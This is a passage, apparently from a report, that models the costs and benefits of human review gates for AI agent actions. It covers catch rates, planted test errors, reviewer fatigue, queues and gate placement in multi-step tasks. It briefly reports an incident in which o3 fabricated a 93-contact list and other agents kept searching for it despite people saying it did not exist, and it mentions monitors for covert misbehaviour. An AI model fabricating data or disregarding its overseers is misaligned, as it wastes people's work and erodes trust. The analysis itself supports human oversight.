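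An extra minute of reading costs $1 and is worthwhile if it raises the catch rate by more than $1 / (pL). For a database change, pL is $300, so a gain of a third of a percentage point is enough. For a $400 refund, pL is $4, so the minute would have to raise the catch rate by 25 percentage points. The company should encourage slow reviews of database changes and quick reviews of refunds, if it reviews refunds at all.

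### Rare errors are easier to miss

The studies so far made errors much more common than they usually are at a gate. Half the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, but the database agent is wrong once in 200 changes. Research on visual search suggests this difference matters.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 image in 100 did.

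Fleck and Mitroff (2007) argued that many of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing "no" and did so before they could stop themselves. When the researchers let participants correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder images resembling X-rays of luggage and found that people missed many rare targets even when they could correct their answers.

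Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added a set of mammograms to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the set. When they read the same set in a session where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12 per cent.

Wolfe and colleagues later attributed the effect mainly to a change in how readily people say "yes". When targets are rare, people miss more of them but also raise fewer false alarms. At a review gate, the catch rate and the false rejection rate would then fall together. For a $400 refund, suppose the catch rate falls from 60 to 40 per cent and the false rejection rate from 5 to 1 per cent. With the earlier $20 cost for each false rejection, the gate loses about 60 cents per refund both before and after these changes. For database changes, missed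 errors cost far more than false rejections, so a similar fall in the catch rate would do much more harm.

The break-even formula treats p and d as independent, but this research suggests that d may fall as the agent improves. If the database agent's error rate fell to 0.1 per cent and the reviewer still caught 70 per cent of errors, a $40 review would save $42 and just pay for itself. If she caught only half of the errors, the review would save $30, which is less than it costs.

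Reading a database change is different from searching an image, and none of these visual-search studies tested approval of an agent's actions. Dissanayake and colleagues found a hint of a similar effect. Participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. This suggests people become more alert after an error and then quickly relax. However, the comparison covers few tasks, and participants did no better overall on hidden defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one.

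### Planting known errors

A company can measure its own reviewer's catch rate by adding errors to the review queue and counting how many she stops. It could instead audit the actions she approves, but that takes far more work. If 30 of 3,000 refunds are wrong and she stops 18, an auditor would have to check nearly all the refunds she approved to find the other 12.

To plant errors among refunds, the company would:

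1. Collect real mistakes from past audits, such as duplicate payments and wrong amounts.
2. Make similar mistakes in copies of ordinary requests, and present them to the reviewer in the usual format at random times.
3. Make sure that the software cannot carry out a planted request even if she approves it.
4. Record her decision before telling her which requests were planted.

It is fair to tell reviewers that the queue will contain planted errors, as long as they don't know which ones. A second person can also measure the false rejection rate by checking a sample of the real refunds that the reviewer rejects and estimating how many were correct.

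For a catch rate near 60 per cent, the margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is about 19 percentage points with 25 planted errors, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. The company needs more planted errors when the catch rate is closer to its break-even value, which is c / (pL) if repairs and false rejections cost nothing.

For database changes, the break-even catch rate is 13.3 per cent. If the reviewer stops 14 of 20 planted errors, the company can be 95 per cent confident that her catch rate is above 49 per cent, which easily justifies the gate. For $400 refunds, the break-even catch rate is 50 per cent. If her true catch rate is 60 per cent, the company would need about 150 planted refunds, or 25 days at six a day, to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it is above 50 per cent.

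The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones in cost. Suppose the reviewer catches 80 per cent of wrong amounts, which lose the company $50 on average, but only 20 per cent of payments to the wrong person, which lose it $400. If the two kinds of error are equally common, she stops half of all errors but prevents only 27 per cent of the losses. The company should use 27 per cent as d, because d is the share of the loss that review prevents.

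Planting errors makes them more common, which may make the reviewer better at finding them. One planted error a week among 35 database changes would raise the share of wrong requests from 0.5 per cent to about 3 per cent. The measured catch rate would then probably be higher than the rate in a queue without planted errors. The company can reduce this bias by planting fewer errors over a longer period, or keep planting them permanently. Visual-search experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people to keep finding rare ones afterwards. If planted errors have the same effect on reviewers, they would improve the catch rate as well as measure it.

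### When the reviewer is worse than assumed

Much can depend on this number, as Chatrath and colleagues' tests on patients' records show. They assumed a 90 per cent success rate for the human reviewer, which differs from a catch rate because it also counts cases where the agent was already right. If the agent is right in 60 per cent of the cases sent to review, and the reviewer never changes a right answer to a wrong one, she reaches 90 per cent by correcting three-quarters of the errors. If she corrects only half of them, which is closer to what the user studies found, her success rate is 80 per cent.

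The difference can greatly increase the amount of review needed to reach a target. If the agent's success rate is the same on reviewed and unreviewed cases, the share that needs review is

(target − agent's success rate) / (reviewer's success rate − agent's success rate)

If an agent is right 72 per cent of the time and the target is 76 per cent, a reviewer with a 90 per cent success rate has to review 22 per cent of cases, while one with an 80 per cent success rate has to review 50 per cent. An agent that can identify its own doubtful cases needs less review, but the amount still depends on the reviewer's success rate.

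For each agent that reached the 76 per cent target, Chatrath and colleagues calculated the lowest reviewer success rate at which its review policy would still pass. Fifteen of the 16 agents passed at 90 per cent. At 80 per cent, three of those 15 would fail: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. GPT-5.4 sent 39.2 per cent of cases to a person, so a 10-point fall in the reviewer's success rate lowers its combined result by 3.9 points and its lower confidence bound from 79.7 to 75.8 per cent, just below the target. Claude Sonnet 5 relied less on review and would still pass, at 79.6 per cent.

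Sending more cases to a reviewer can make the combined system less accurate. In the half of cases where GPT-5.5 was most confident, it was right 83.7 per cent of the time. If a reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time replaced those answers with her own, accuracy would fall. This would not happen if she corrected errors and left right answers alone, so a company should measure how often its reviewers change right answers to wrong ones before sending them more cases.

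## Adjusting for volume, queues and tired reviewers

Suppose the company grows and its agent issues 30,000 refunds a day instead of 300. At the same error probability of 1 per cent, about 300 refunds a day are now wrong instead of 3, which seems to strengthen the case for a gate. The gate would also need a hundred times as many reviews, which seems to weaken it. If errors are independent and the company can hire as many equally good reviewers as it needs, neither change affects the decision. Leaving aside repairs and false rejections, a gate on N actions is worth its cost when

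N × pdL > N × c

and N cancels out. Reviewing a $400 refund saves $2.40 and costs $2, so the company gains 40 cents per review whether it makes six such refunds a day or 600. A higher volume raises the stakes without changing the answer.

In practice, volume can still matter. Building a gate costs the same however often the company uses it, and one mistake can spoil many later actions. Reviewers also run out of time, and may catch fewer errors as they review more.

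### The fixed cost of a gate

If a gate costs F to build, it has to handle enough actions to earn that back:

N × (pdL − c) > F

Turan (2026) points out in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that agent frameworks can already pause an action for review. The company still has to decide which actions to stop, build a screen that shows the evidence, and test both.

Suppose a review gate costs $10,000 to build. Each review of a database change gains $170, so the gate pays for itself after 59 changes. That takes 12 days at five changes a day, but nearly five years at one a month. Reviewing a $400 refund also passes the test for a single action, but gains only 40 cents. A gate on those refunds would need 25,000 of them to pay for itself, which would take more than 11 years at six a day, so it isn't worth building.

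### One mistake, many wrong actions

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes four agents that were organising an event together. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list, and each agent lost more than eight hours of work. The invention could have wasted even more time if more agents had shared the files.

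The operations agent could spread a mistake in a similar way. Suppose it keeps notes on the returns policy and consults them for every refund. One note in 1,000 is wrong, and it takes a week for somebody to find it. Until then, the wrong note causes errors in 1 refund in 20, each losing $50. At 300 refunds a day, that is 105 wrong refunds and a loss of $5,250. If reviewing a note costs $10 and catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones, each review prevents an average loss of only $3.15, so the company should let the agent save notes without review.

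At 3,000 refunds a day, the same wrong note costs $52,500 and a review saves $31.50. The agent writes no more notes than before, but the company should now review every one, because L for a note grows with the number of refunds that depend on it.

If the company reviews the refunds instead, the reviewer only has to catch one made under the wrong rule for the company to correct the note and stop the rest. If she catches 60 per cent of such refunds, she has a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one of the first five, though the chance is lower if she tends to miss them for the same reason.

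### When there isn't time to review everything

A refund takes 90 seconds of the reviewer's time on average, counting the 15 seconds she needs to get back to other work. Reviewing all 300 would take 7.5 hours a day. Suppose the only employee who can do it has two hours, and the refunds fall into four kinds:

| Kind of refund | Number per day | Error probability | Amount | Minutes per review | Saving per review | Saving per minute |
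|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several items | 30 | 2% | $600 | 2 | $7.20 | $3.60 |
| One expensive item | 60 | 1% | $500 | 1.5 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Disputed damage | 30 | 5% | $200 | 4 | $6.00 | $1.50 |
| Cancelled order | 180 | 0.1% | $50 | 1 | $0.03 | $0.03 |

Each review costs $1 a minute plus 50 cents for delay and evidence. By the usual test, the company should review everything except cancelled orders, but that would take 4.5 hours. How much it saves in two hours depends on the order in which she works:

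| What she reviews first | What fits into two hours | Loss prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever arrives first | About 80 refunds of all kinds | $155 |
| Refunds most likely to be wrong | 30 disputed | $180 |
| Refunds with the largest saving per review | 30 with several items, 15 disputed | $306 |
| Refunds with the largest saving per minute | 30 with several items, 40 expensive | $336 |

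Ranking by saving per minute does best because the reviewer is short of time. Checking a disputed refund saves twice as much as checking an expensive single item, but takes almost three times as long.

The company can build this shortage into the break-even formula. If the reviewer had one more minute, she would spend it on expensive single items, where a 1.5-minute review saves $3 and costs $2. The extra minute would therefore gain about 67 cents. Economists call this the *shadow price* (λ) of her time, meaning what one more unit of a scarce resource would be worth. A review that takes t minutes uses up time worth λt elsewhere, so it is worthwhile only when

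pdL > c + λt

and the break-even point becomes

p* = (c + λt) / (dL)

For disputed damage, c is $4.50 and λt is $2.67. Adding λt to the cost of review raises the break-even point from 3.75 to about 6 per cent. The actual error probability is 5 per cent, so a review that was worthwhile with unlimited reviewer time no longer is.

The shadow price also shows what more staff time would be worth. Another half hour would gain $20 a day beyond its cost, because she could finish the expensive items. The next two hours would gain $45 in total from disputed refunds. After that, λ is zero, and further time would be wasted on cancelled orders.

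A company with many kinds of action can find λ by trial and error, raising it until the selected reviews fit the available time. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to train a system that divides cases between a model and a person. It raises the penalty for sending cases to the person whenever the system exceeds that person's workload limit.

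Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested a similar ranking in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, using 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong. Their score multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could correct it, then divides by review cost. When only 20 per cent of the answers could be reviewed, ranking by risk alone and ranking by this score found almost the same number of wrong answers, but about 102 of those chosen by the score were correctable, compared with 43 of those chosen by risk alone.

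The test involved no human reviewers, and the researchers set the scores for impact and ease of correction themselves. Their ranking left more of the severe errors unreviewed because many of them were hard to correct. This is a bigger problem at a gate, where a reviewer can stop a wrong payment without knowing the right amount. A company should therefore use the catch rate in its ranking instead of the ease of correction.

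Park and colleagues also note that when reviews differ in length, ranking them by value per minute only approximates the best selection, which may fill the available time more completely. The difference is small for refunds, which take a few minutes each to review, but it can be large for database changes. These take 35 minutes each, so only three fit into two hours, leaving 15 minutes unused.

Ranking also requires seeing all the requests at once, but refund requests arrive throughout the day. The reviewer can instead use the previous week's λ to decide whether to review each one as it arrives. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly treats human attention as a limited resource to allocate as cases arrive. It cites one comparison of monitors for covert misbehaviour, in which sending only selected cases to people improved detection by about 15 per cent at the same rate of false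 alarms.

### How long requests wait

The delay in c also depends on volume. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula from queueing theory. For one reviewer and requests that arrive at random, it is

average wait = u / (1 − u) × (1 + v) / 2 × average review time

where u is the share of her time that reviews take up, and v is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. In the earlier example of nine quick reviews and one slow one, which averaged 75 seconds, v is about 1.4. A refund then waits 1.5 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, 6 minutes if she is busy 80 per cent of the time and 29 minutes at 95 per cent. If every review took exactly 75 seconds, the waits would be less than half as long.

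At 10 cents an hour, even a 29-minute delay costs only about 5 cents. But a backlog builds when requests arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) simulates this by adding new requests to the previous day's backlog and subtracting those resolved. If the company held all 300 refunds a day for review and the reviewer cleared 80, the backlog would grow by 220 a day. After five days, a new refund would join a queue of 1,100 and wait almost two weeks. That delay alone would cost about $33.

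Missed errors can also lengthen the queue if the same people have to fix them. In an example by Bartolucci and Vivo, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15 per cent of drafts contain a missed error that returns as more work. The average time per task falls to 51 minutes. But if one task arrives every two hours, the formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI, compared with 33 minutes by hand, because a few very long tasks hold up everything behind them. Waits are shorter with AI only when tasks arrive at more than about 76 per cent of the rate staff could handle by hand.

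After choosing which actions to review, the company must also choose their order. Suppose two requests take ten minutes each to review, and delay costs $3 a minute for one and $1 a minute for the other. Reviewing the more urgent one first costs $50 in delay, while the reverse order costs $70. When reviews take equal time, the best order is from the highest delay cost per minute to the lowest, which is a case of *Smith's rule*. This order can differ from the ranking by savings, since a risky database change may be well worth reviewing but can wait until the evening.

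Smith's rule is not enough when agents can do other work while they wait, or can look for the answer themselves. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) model several such agents sharing one person. They prove that no ranking based on each task separately is always optimal, because the cost of a question depends on which other questions it delays. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its average cost was 18 to 31 per cent lower than that of three common rules for when to ask. They assume the person always answers correctly, so the model covers delay but not missed errors.

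### Why busy reviewers check less

Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer decide how carefully to check each draft. She looks at it briefly and estimates the probability π that it contains an error. She then chooses a review time r to minimise

θr + Kπe^(−κr)

The first term is the cost of her time, at θ per hour. The second is the expected loss from an error she misses. K is the loss if she misses one, and κ measures her skill, meaning how quickly checking reduces the remaining risk.

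At the start of a review, each further hour costs θ and reduces the expected loss at a rate of κKπ. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if κKπ is larger than θ, which gives a threshold of

π* = θ / (κK)

This has the same form as p* = c / (dL), except that θ depends on the queue. A minute of checking delays every request waiting behind the one being checked, so it causes no further delay when nobody is waiting. In this model, halving the reviewer's spare time quadruples θ, other things being equal.

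Suppose each minute spent checking a $400 refund halves the remaining risk. If a minute of checking costs $1, a check is worthwhile when the refund has more than a 0.36 per cent chance of being wrong. If a busy queue raises the cost to $3 a minute, that threshold rises to 1.08 per cent. A refund with a 1 per cent chance of being wrong would then be checked on a quiet day but not on a busy one.

Bartolucci and Vivo calculated what happens when a larger share of drafts look risky but the total number of drafts stays the same. The share of time the reviewer was busy rose from 50 to 62 per cent, and the average wait more than doubled. θ rose from 0.426 to 1.316. With κ and K both set to 2, the threshold rose from 0.106 to 0.329. A draft with a 20 per cent chance of error would therefore have been checked before the change but not after it.

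In the model this is the best use of limited time, so telling reviewers to be more careful would only make the queue longer. Adding reviewers would lower θ, which would lower the threshold. But Bartolucci and Vivo have not tested the model on real reviewers, and when its equations have more than one solution, they report only the least congested one. Real reviewers could behave worse than those in the model if their manager judges them on queue length, because they would then have little reason to take all of K into account.

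### What happens when reviewers get tired

The queue model gives a reason to check less even if the reviewer never tires. Turan simulates a reviewer who does. Her chance of catching a dangerous action depends on how many reviews (ℓ) she has already done:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every error until she reaches her capacity of C reviews. Each further review lowers her reliability by 2 percentage points until it reaches 20 per cent. With a capacity of 25, her reliability is 60 per cent after 45 reviews and 20 per cent after 65.

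Turan applied this to 125 actions by coding agents, 83 of which counted as dangerous. A language model gave the less obvious ones a risk score, and fixed rules scored the rest. Actions above a chosen score went to the reviewer. If few actions go to her, the scoring lets dangerous ones through. If many do, she gets tired and misses them herself. The best rate lies in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share sent to her that minimises missed danger | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if she reviews everything |
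|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Increasing the reviewer's capacity from 10 to 50 helps more than choosing the best share for a reviewer with a capacity of 10.

These percentages don't predict how a real gate would perform. Turan assumed that reviewers tire, and acknowledges that the finding that reviewing everything is worse follows directly from that assumption. Turan alone decided which actions were dangerous, then had language models playing three different reviewers label the same actions to check how far opinions differ. The models agreed only moderately with one another, and their majority label matched Turan's 74 per cent of the time. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, compared with 1 in 200 database changes in the running example. The simulation also counts only missed dangers, and including the cost of reviews would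 favour sending fewer actions for review.

Other assumptions about fatigue are just as plausible. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, people improve as they warm up, then decline. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, assume no fixed pattern. Their system tracks whether a person's recent decisions were right and sends her fewer cases when her accuracy falls. They tested it on simulated experts. At a gate, planted errors could provide the record of right and wrong decisions such a system needs.

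Mou and colleagues also cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.7 per cent in the early morning to 71.7 per cent in the late morning. In the terms used here, the false rejection rate rose from about 17 to 28 per cent. A tired reviewer can therefore make a gate less worthwhile by stopping more correct actions, even if she still catches as many wrong ones.

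*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence from ordinary work with agents. The study followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects, and compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones. The approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, while the median time between a submission and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review between people's first reviews and their latest.

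The queue model would predict longer waits and less scrutiny, and participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* also described becoming less careful over time. But Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so they cannot rule out that the agents improved and deserved more approvals. Submissions had not become smaller, and approvals of code written by people fell over the same months. That fall makes it less likely that reviewers became more lenient in general, but it would also fit an improvement in the agents' code.

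### A gate that pays only early in the session

A falling catch rate can reverse the decision about a gate within a single session. With the catch rates from the tester experiment by Anthropic, a $40 review and a $60,000 loss, the database gate has these break-even points:

| Point in the session | Catch rate | Break-even point (p*) | Gain or loss per review at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 17% | 0.39% | $11 gain |
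| After 50 or more prompts | 5% | 1.33% | $25 loss |

The agent gets 0.5 per cent of database changes wrong throughout the session, but reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors as it goes on, so the same review gate saves money early and loses money later. If the catch rate fell steadily from 17 to 5 per cent over the first 50 prompts, the gate would start losing money after about 15 prompts. The exact point is uncertain because the figures come from people who approved prompts in seconds, and part of the fall may reflect differences between testers.

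If reviewing does cause the fall in the catch rate, each review makes later ones less effective. Assuming the same steady fall, one more prompt lowers the catch rate by 0.24 percentage points. The expected loss from a database change is $300, so each later database review is worth 72 cents less. A draft edit reviewed before the day's five database changes therefore costs $3.60 in missed errors plus $1 for the review itself, and reviewing it saves only six cents. Removing the gate on drafts or moving the database changes to the start of the reviewer's session would make the database gate more valuable.

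### Setting a limit on reviews

Reid and colleagues recommend that a company limit how many reviews each person does in a given period, with a separate limit for each level of risk. It can check whether the limits are right by tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how many planted errors they catch. When the load exceeds a limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

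*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes scoring submissions by the work they cause reviewers, notes that a cap on review time protects reviewers however inaccurate the scores are. If a company ranked requests badly, its reviewers would still waste some time on the wrong ones, but the cap would keep them from being overloaded.

Whether requests above the limit should wait or run without review depends on how long the overload will last. If tomorrow will be just as busy, postponing reviews only builds a backlog. If the overload comes from a one-day sale, the reviewer may have time for them the next day. Holding a refund for 24 hours costs another $2.40. Reviewing a refund for several items would still gain $2.30 after that cost, so the company should hold it. Holding and reviewing a disputed refund would lose 90 cents, so the company should pay it without review.

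## Choosing where in a chain of steps to put the gate

The calculations so far treated each action as a separate decision. Many tasks are chains in which each step builds on the one before, so an early mistake carries into the later steps. The company then has to decide both whether a person should review the work and at which step.

### How errors build up

Suppose that once a month the operations agent permanently deletes the accounts of former customers. It prepares the job in five steps:

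1. It makes a plan, which sets out the accounts that count as closed.
2. It draws up a list of those accounts.
3. It writes a script to delete them.
4. It tests the script on a copy of the database.
5. It writes the final command for the live database.

The software then runs the command, and nobody can bring the accounts back. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that all five are right is 0.99^5, or 95.1 per cent. That leaves a 4.9 per cent chance of at least one error. For n steps with error probability p, the chance is

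1 − (1 − p)^n

It rises to 9.6 per cent for ten steps and 39.5 per cent for fifty.

The steps need not be independent. In *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, a study of production lines, Raviv (2012) defines p as the chance that a step fails when every earlier step was right. If the plan is wrong, the job is wrong whatever happens in later steps.

Small differences in p matter a lot in long chains. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate that an agent that gets 90 per cent of steps right will complete only about 35 per cent of ten-step tasks without an error, which was close to the scores on several benchmarks at the time. Darapaneni and colleagues apply the same formula to agents that pass a task from one to the next. If each handover loses 3 per cent of what the user intended, five handovers lose about 14 per cent and ten lose about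 26 per cent.

### Comparing the positions

To compare positions for the gate, suppose that:

- A wrong deletion costs $6,000.
- Each gate costs $10 for interruption, delay and evidence, plus $6 for every step the reviewer reads. Reviewing all five steps at once costs $40, the same as the database reviews in earlier examples.
- The reviewer reads only the steps since the last gate. She catches 80 per cent of errors in the latest step and 5 percentage points fewer for each step further back, because later work hides them. At a single gate after step 5, she catches 70 per cent on average.
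- When she catches an error, the agent redoes everything from the faulty step up to the gate, at $20 a step.

| Position of the gates | Review cost | Chance that the deletion is still wrong | Expected loss | Rework | Total per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | $0 | 4.90% | $294 | $0 | $294 |
| After the plan | $16 | 4.13% | $248 | $0 | $264 |
| After every step | $80 | 1.00% | $60 | $1 | $141 |
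| Just before the deletion | $40 | 1.49% | $89 | $2 | $131 |
| After step 3 and just before the deletion | $50 | 1.19% | $72 | $1 | $123 |

Each of the five steps can have a gate after it or not, which makes 32 arrangements. The cheapest has two gates, one just before the deletion and one after either step 2 or step 3. The 16 arrangements with a gate just before the deletion cost between $123 and $141, and the 16 without one cost at least $158. The company should therefore decide on that gate first and worry less about the others.

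The best number of gates depends on how much a wrong deletion costs. With the other assumptions unchanged, no gate is worth its cost if the loss is below about $1,200. Between about $1,200 and $3,100, the cheapest arrangement is a single gate before the deletion. A second gate is worth adding above about $3,100, and a third above about $9,800. Above about $20,000, the company should review every step.

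### What favours an early or a late gate

A reviewer who checks just before the deletion can catch an error from any of the five steps, including the four that a reviewer of the plan alone would not see. After the deletion, even a reviewer who found every error could only record the damage and prevent the same mistake next month, because the accounts would already be gone.

The software also has to enforce the reviewer's decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without blocking the action.

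An earlier gate saves work that the agent would otherwise build on a mistake, and it may let the reviewer catch the mistake while it is still easy to see. In the deletion example, almost all the benefit comes from catching mistakes more easily. Adding a second gate after step 3 reduces the expected loss by about $18 but saves less than $1 of rework. If errors were equally easy to catch at any point, that gate would be worth its cost only if redoing a step cost more than about $240.

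Sometimes later work hides a mistake completely. In *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, Trippi (1968) gives the example of a component that a factory can test easily before the outer casing goes on, but not at all afterwards. The final deletion command could hide a mistake in the same way if it shows only the name of a script and the number of accounts. A reviewer at that point also needs the plan and the list to tell whether the agent chose the right accounts. She may also mistake symptoms for causes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* illustrates a planning error that causes four visible defects. A reviewer who saw only those defects might have the agent repair all four without correcting the plan.

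Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, make an economic argument for checking late. In their model, a person verifies only the output of the last step in a chain of AI work, so adding a step requires no extra review, though it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds. In their example, a data scientist spends the same effort checking a report whether the AI only wrote it or also ran the analysis behind it.

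Checking a long chain of steps could plausibly take no more effort than checking a short one if the output shows whether the work is right. But a report based on the wrong data can look as good as a correct one, and then the reviewer has to go back through the analysis. Demirer and colleagues find that AI tends to carry out neighbouring steps in a workflow, as their model predicts, but this is evidence about which work people give to AI, not about how much effort it takes to check.

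The experiment by Zhou and colleagues suggests that catching an agent's mistake at the end takes more time than catching it earlier. They first watched eight people check agents' work. When the result looked wrong, people usually went back to the start, searched for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers then wrote a program that estimates how long each of these stages takes and places checks to minimise the total time.

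They tested its schedule on 48 people supervising simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. With checks during the task, participants took an average of 229 seconds, compared with 265 when they checked only at the end. Each check took 38 per cent less time, because there were fewer steps to consider. The benefit depended heavily on where the error was:

| Position of the error | Effect of adding earlier checks on total time |
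|---|---|
| Early | About 29% less |
| Middle | About 2% less |
| Late | 4.5% more |

Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the savings would be smaller with a more reliable agent. The program also includes only time and is based on the assumption that a person who checks a step judges it correctly, but participants in the earlier study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. The results are good evidence that early checks can reduce rework, but they don't show where to put a gate when a missed error could destroy data.

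Companies can also group steps into stages and check only between them. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (2026) describes an agent that looks for improvements to the models that rank adverts. The agent works alone within each of five stages, and at every boundary an engineer can approve the next stage, ask for changes or end the session.

The order of the steps also affects how many gates the company needs. Suppose the agent emailed the former customers after step 2 to say that their accounts were about to be deleted. It could not take those emails back, so the company would need one gate before the emails and another before the deletion. If the agent instead sent the emails after step 5, just before the deletion, one gate could cover both.

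### Inspection stations in factories

Manufacturers have the same problem when they decide where to inspect products along a production line. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, varied both the amount and location of inspection to minimise the total cost of inspection and scrap. They showed that the cheapest programme lies at an extreme, which Trippi explains as inspecting either every item or none at each possible point, as in Deming's rule for incoming parts. White (1966), in *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans*, reached a similar result, under certain conditions, for a line on which good items replace defective ones.

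The result reduces the problem to a choice of inspection points, which *dynamic programming* can solve. It starts at the end of the line and finds the cheapest way to finish from each point, reusing those answers as it works backwards. In the deletion example, suppose there is a gate after step 3. Finishing with one more gate, just before the deletion, costs about $49, while finishing with gates after both remaining steps costs about $56. This rules out any arrangement with gates after step 3 and both later steps, whatever happens before step 3.

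*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) treats the problem as finding the shortest route on a map. Each inspection point is a place on the map, and the distance between two places is the cost of going from one inspection to the next. With 20 steps there are about a million arrangements of gates, but only 230 stretches between one gate and the next or between the last gate and the end. If a step needs inspection before a later step covers it up, Raviv removes every route that skips that inspection. A company could require a gate before an irreversible step in the same way.

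Trippi's model assumes that inspectors never miss a defect. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, allowed for inspection errors. An item that has passed inspection may still be defective, and the calculation for later stages must include that risk. In the deletion example, a plan the reviewer has approved is still wrong about 1 time in 500. Eppen and Hurst found that each stage usually has one range of defect probabilities in which inspection is best and one in which it isn't, but that this is not always so. A gate within a chain may therefore have no single break-even error probability, since its value also depends on the gates after it.

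*The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (Ballou and Pazer, 1982) compared inspectors with a constant error rate to inspectors whose performance varied. Under certain conditions, the level of error greatly affected how many inspection stations a line should have, where they should be and what each good unit cost. The variation in performance made little difference.

Both findings make sense for the deletion job. If the reviewer caught half as many errors at every position, the cheapest arrangement would have one gate instead of two, because a second review would no longer prevent enough loss to cover its cost. The total would rise from $123 to about $233. But a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors on good days and 50 per cent on bad ones lets through the same share on average as one who always catches 70 per cent, provided errors are equally common on both kinds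 of day.

Having a second person review the same steps is less useful than it appears. *The Two-Inspector Problem* describes a "fault rate effect", in which inspectors detect a smaller share of defects at each successive inspection. If two reviewers each caught 70 per cent of errors independently, together they would catch 91 per cent. With the fault rate effect, the second would catch less than 70 per cent of the errors the first had missed, so the total would be below 91 per cent.

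Trippi also found that total cost changed relatively little when inspection points were somewhat misplaced. The same is true of the deletion example, as long as a gate comes before the deletion. This tolerance is useful because a company will rarely know its catch rates to within 5 percentage points.

### How much of the work to leave unreviewed

Darapaneni and colleagues approach error build-up differently. Instead of choosing positions, they ask what share of an agent's actions, a, should run without review. If c is the cost of a review and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, the average cost per action is

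T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

The first term is the cost of reviewing the remaining actions. The second is the harm from the unreviewed ones, where β measures how strongly errors spread among them. When β is zero, this is the all-or-nothing comparison described earlier. When β is positive, each unreviewed action does more harm as the share of unreviewed actions grows.

To find the cheapest share, differentiate T and set the result to zero:

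−c + h + 2βha = 0

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

The second derivative, 2βh, is positive, so this is a minimum. If h is at least as large as c, a* is zero or negative and the company should review everything. If h is below c / (1 + 2β), a* is above 1 and the company should review nothing. Between these limits, the company should review only some of the actions. The book's summary, that full autonomy is not worthwhile when harm is below review cost, is therefore too strong.

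With β at 1.5, the book gives an a* of 0.78 for a low-stakes agent whose harm per action is "a third of review cost", but that figure follows from a harm-to-cost ratio of 0.3. A ratio of one third gives 0.67, so the company would review a third of the actions instead of about a fifth. For a medium-stakes agent with a ratio of 0.8, a* is 0.08.

For the $85 refunds in the running example, h is 85 cents and c is $2. If β were 1.5, the cheapest policy would leave about 45 per cent of them unreviewed, at an average cost of $1.74 per refund, compared with $2 for reviewing all of them and about $2.13 for reviewing none. Without any spread of errors, reviewing none would be cheapest, at 85 cents per refund.

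Darapaneni and colleagues present the model as conceptual, not as an estimate. To measure β and the ratio of harm to review cost, they suggest logging an agent's actions for a week and recording which ones someone reviewed and which caused harm. A week may be far too short if errors are rare.

The formula also treats all actions alike, so it can't show where to put a gate. In the deletion job, the total cost is $264 with a single gate after the plan and $131 with a single gate just before the deletion. T(a) is mainly useful for explaining why reviewing part of the work can be better than reviewing all or none of it when errors spread.

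### Approving a plan or approving each command

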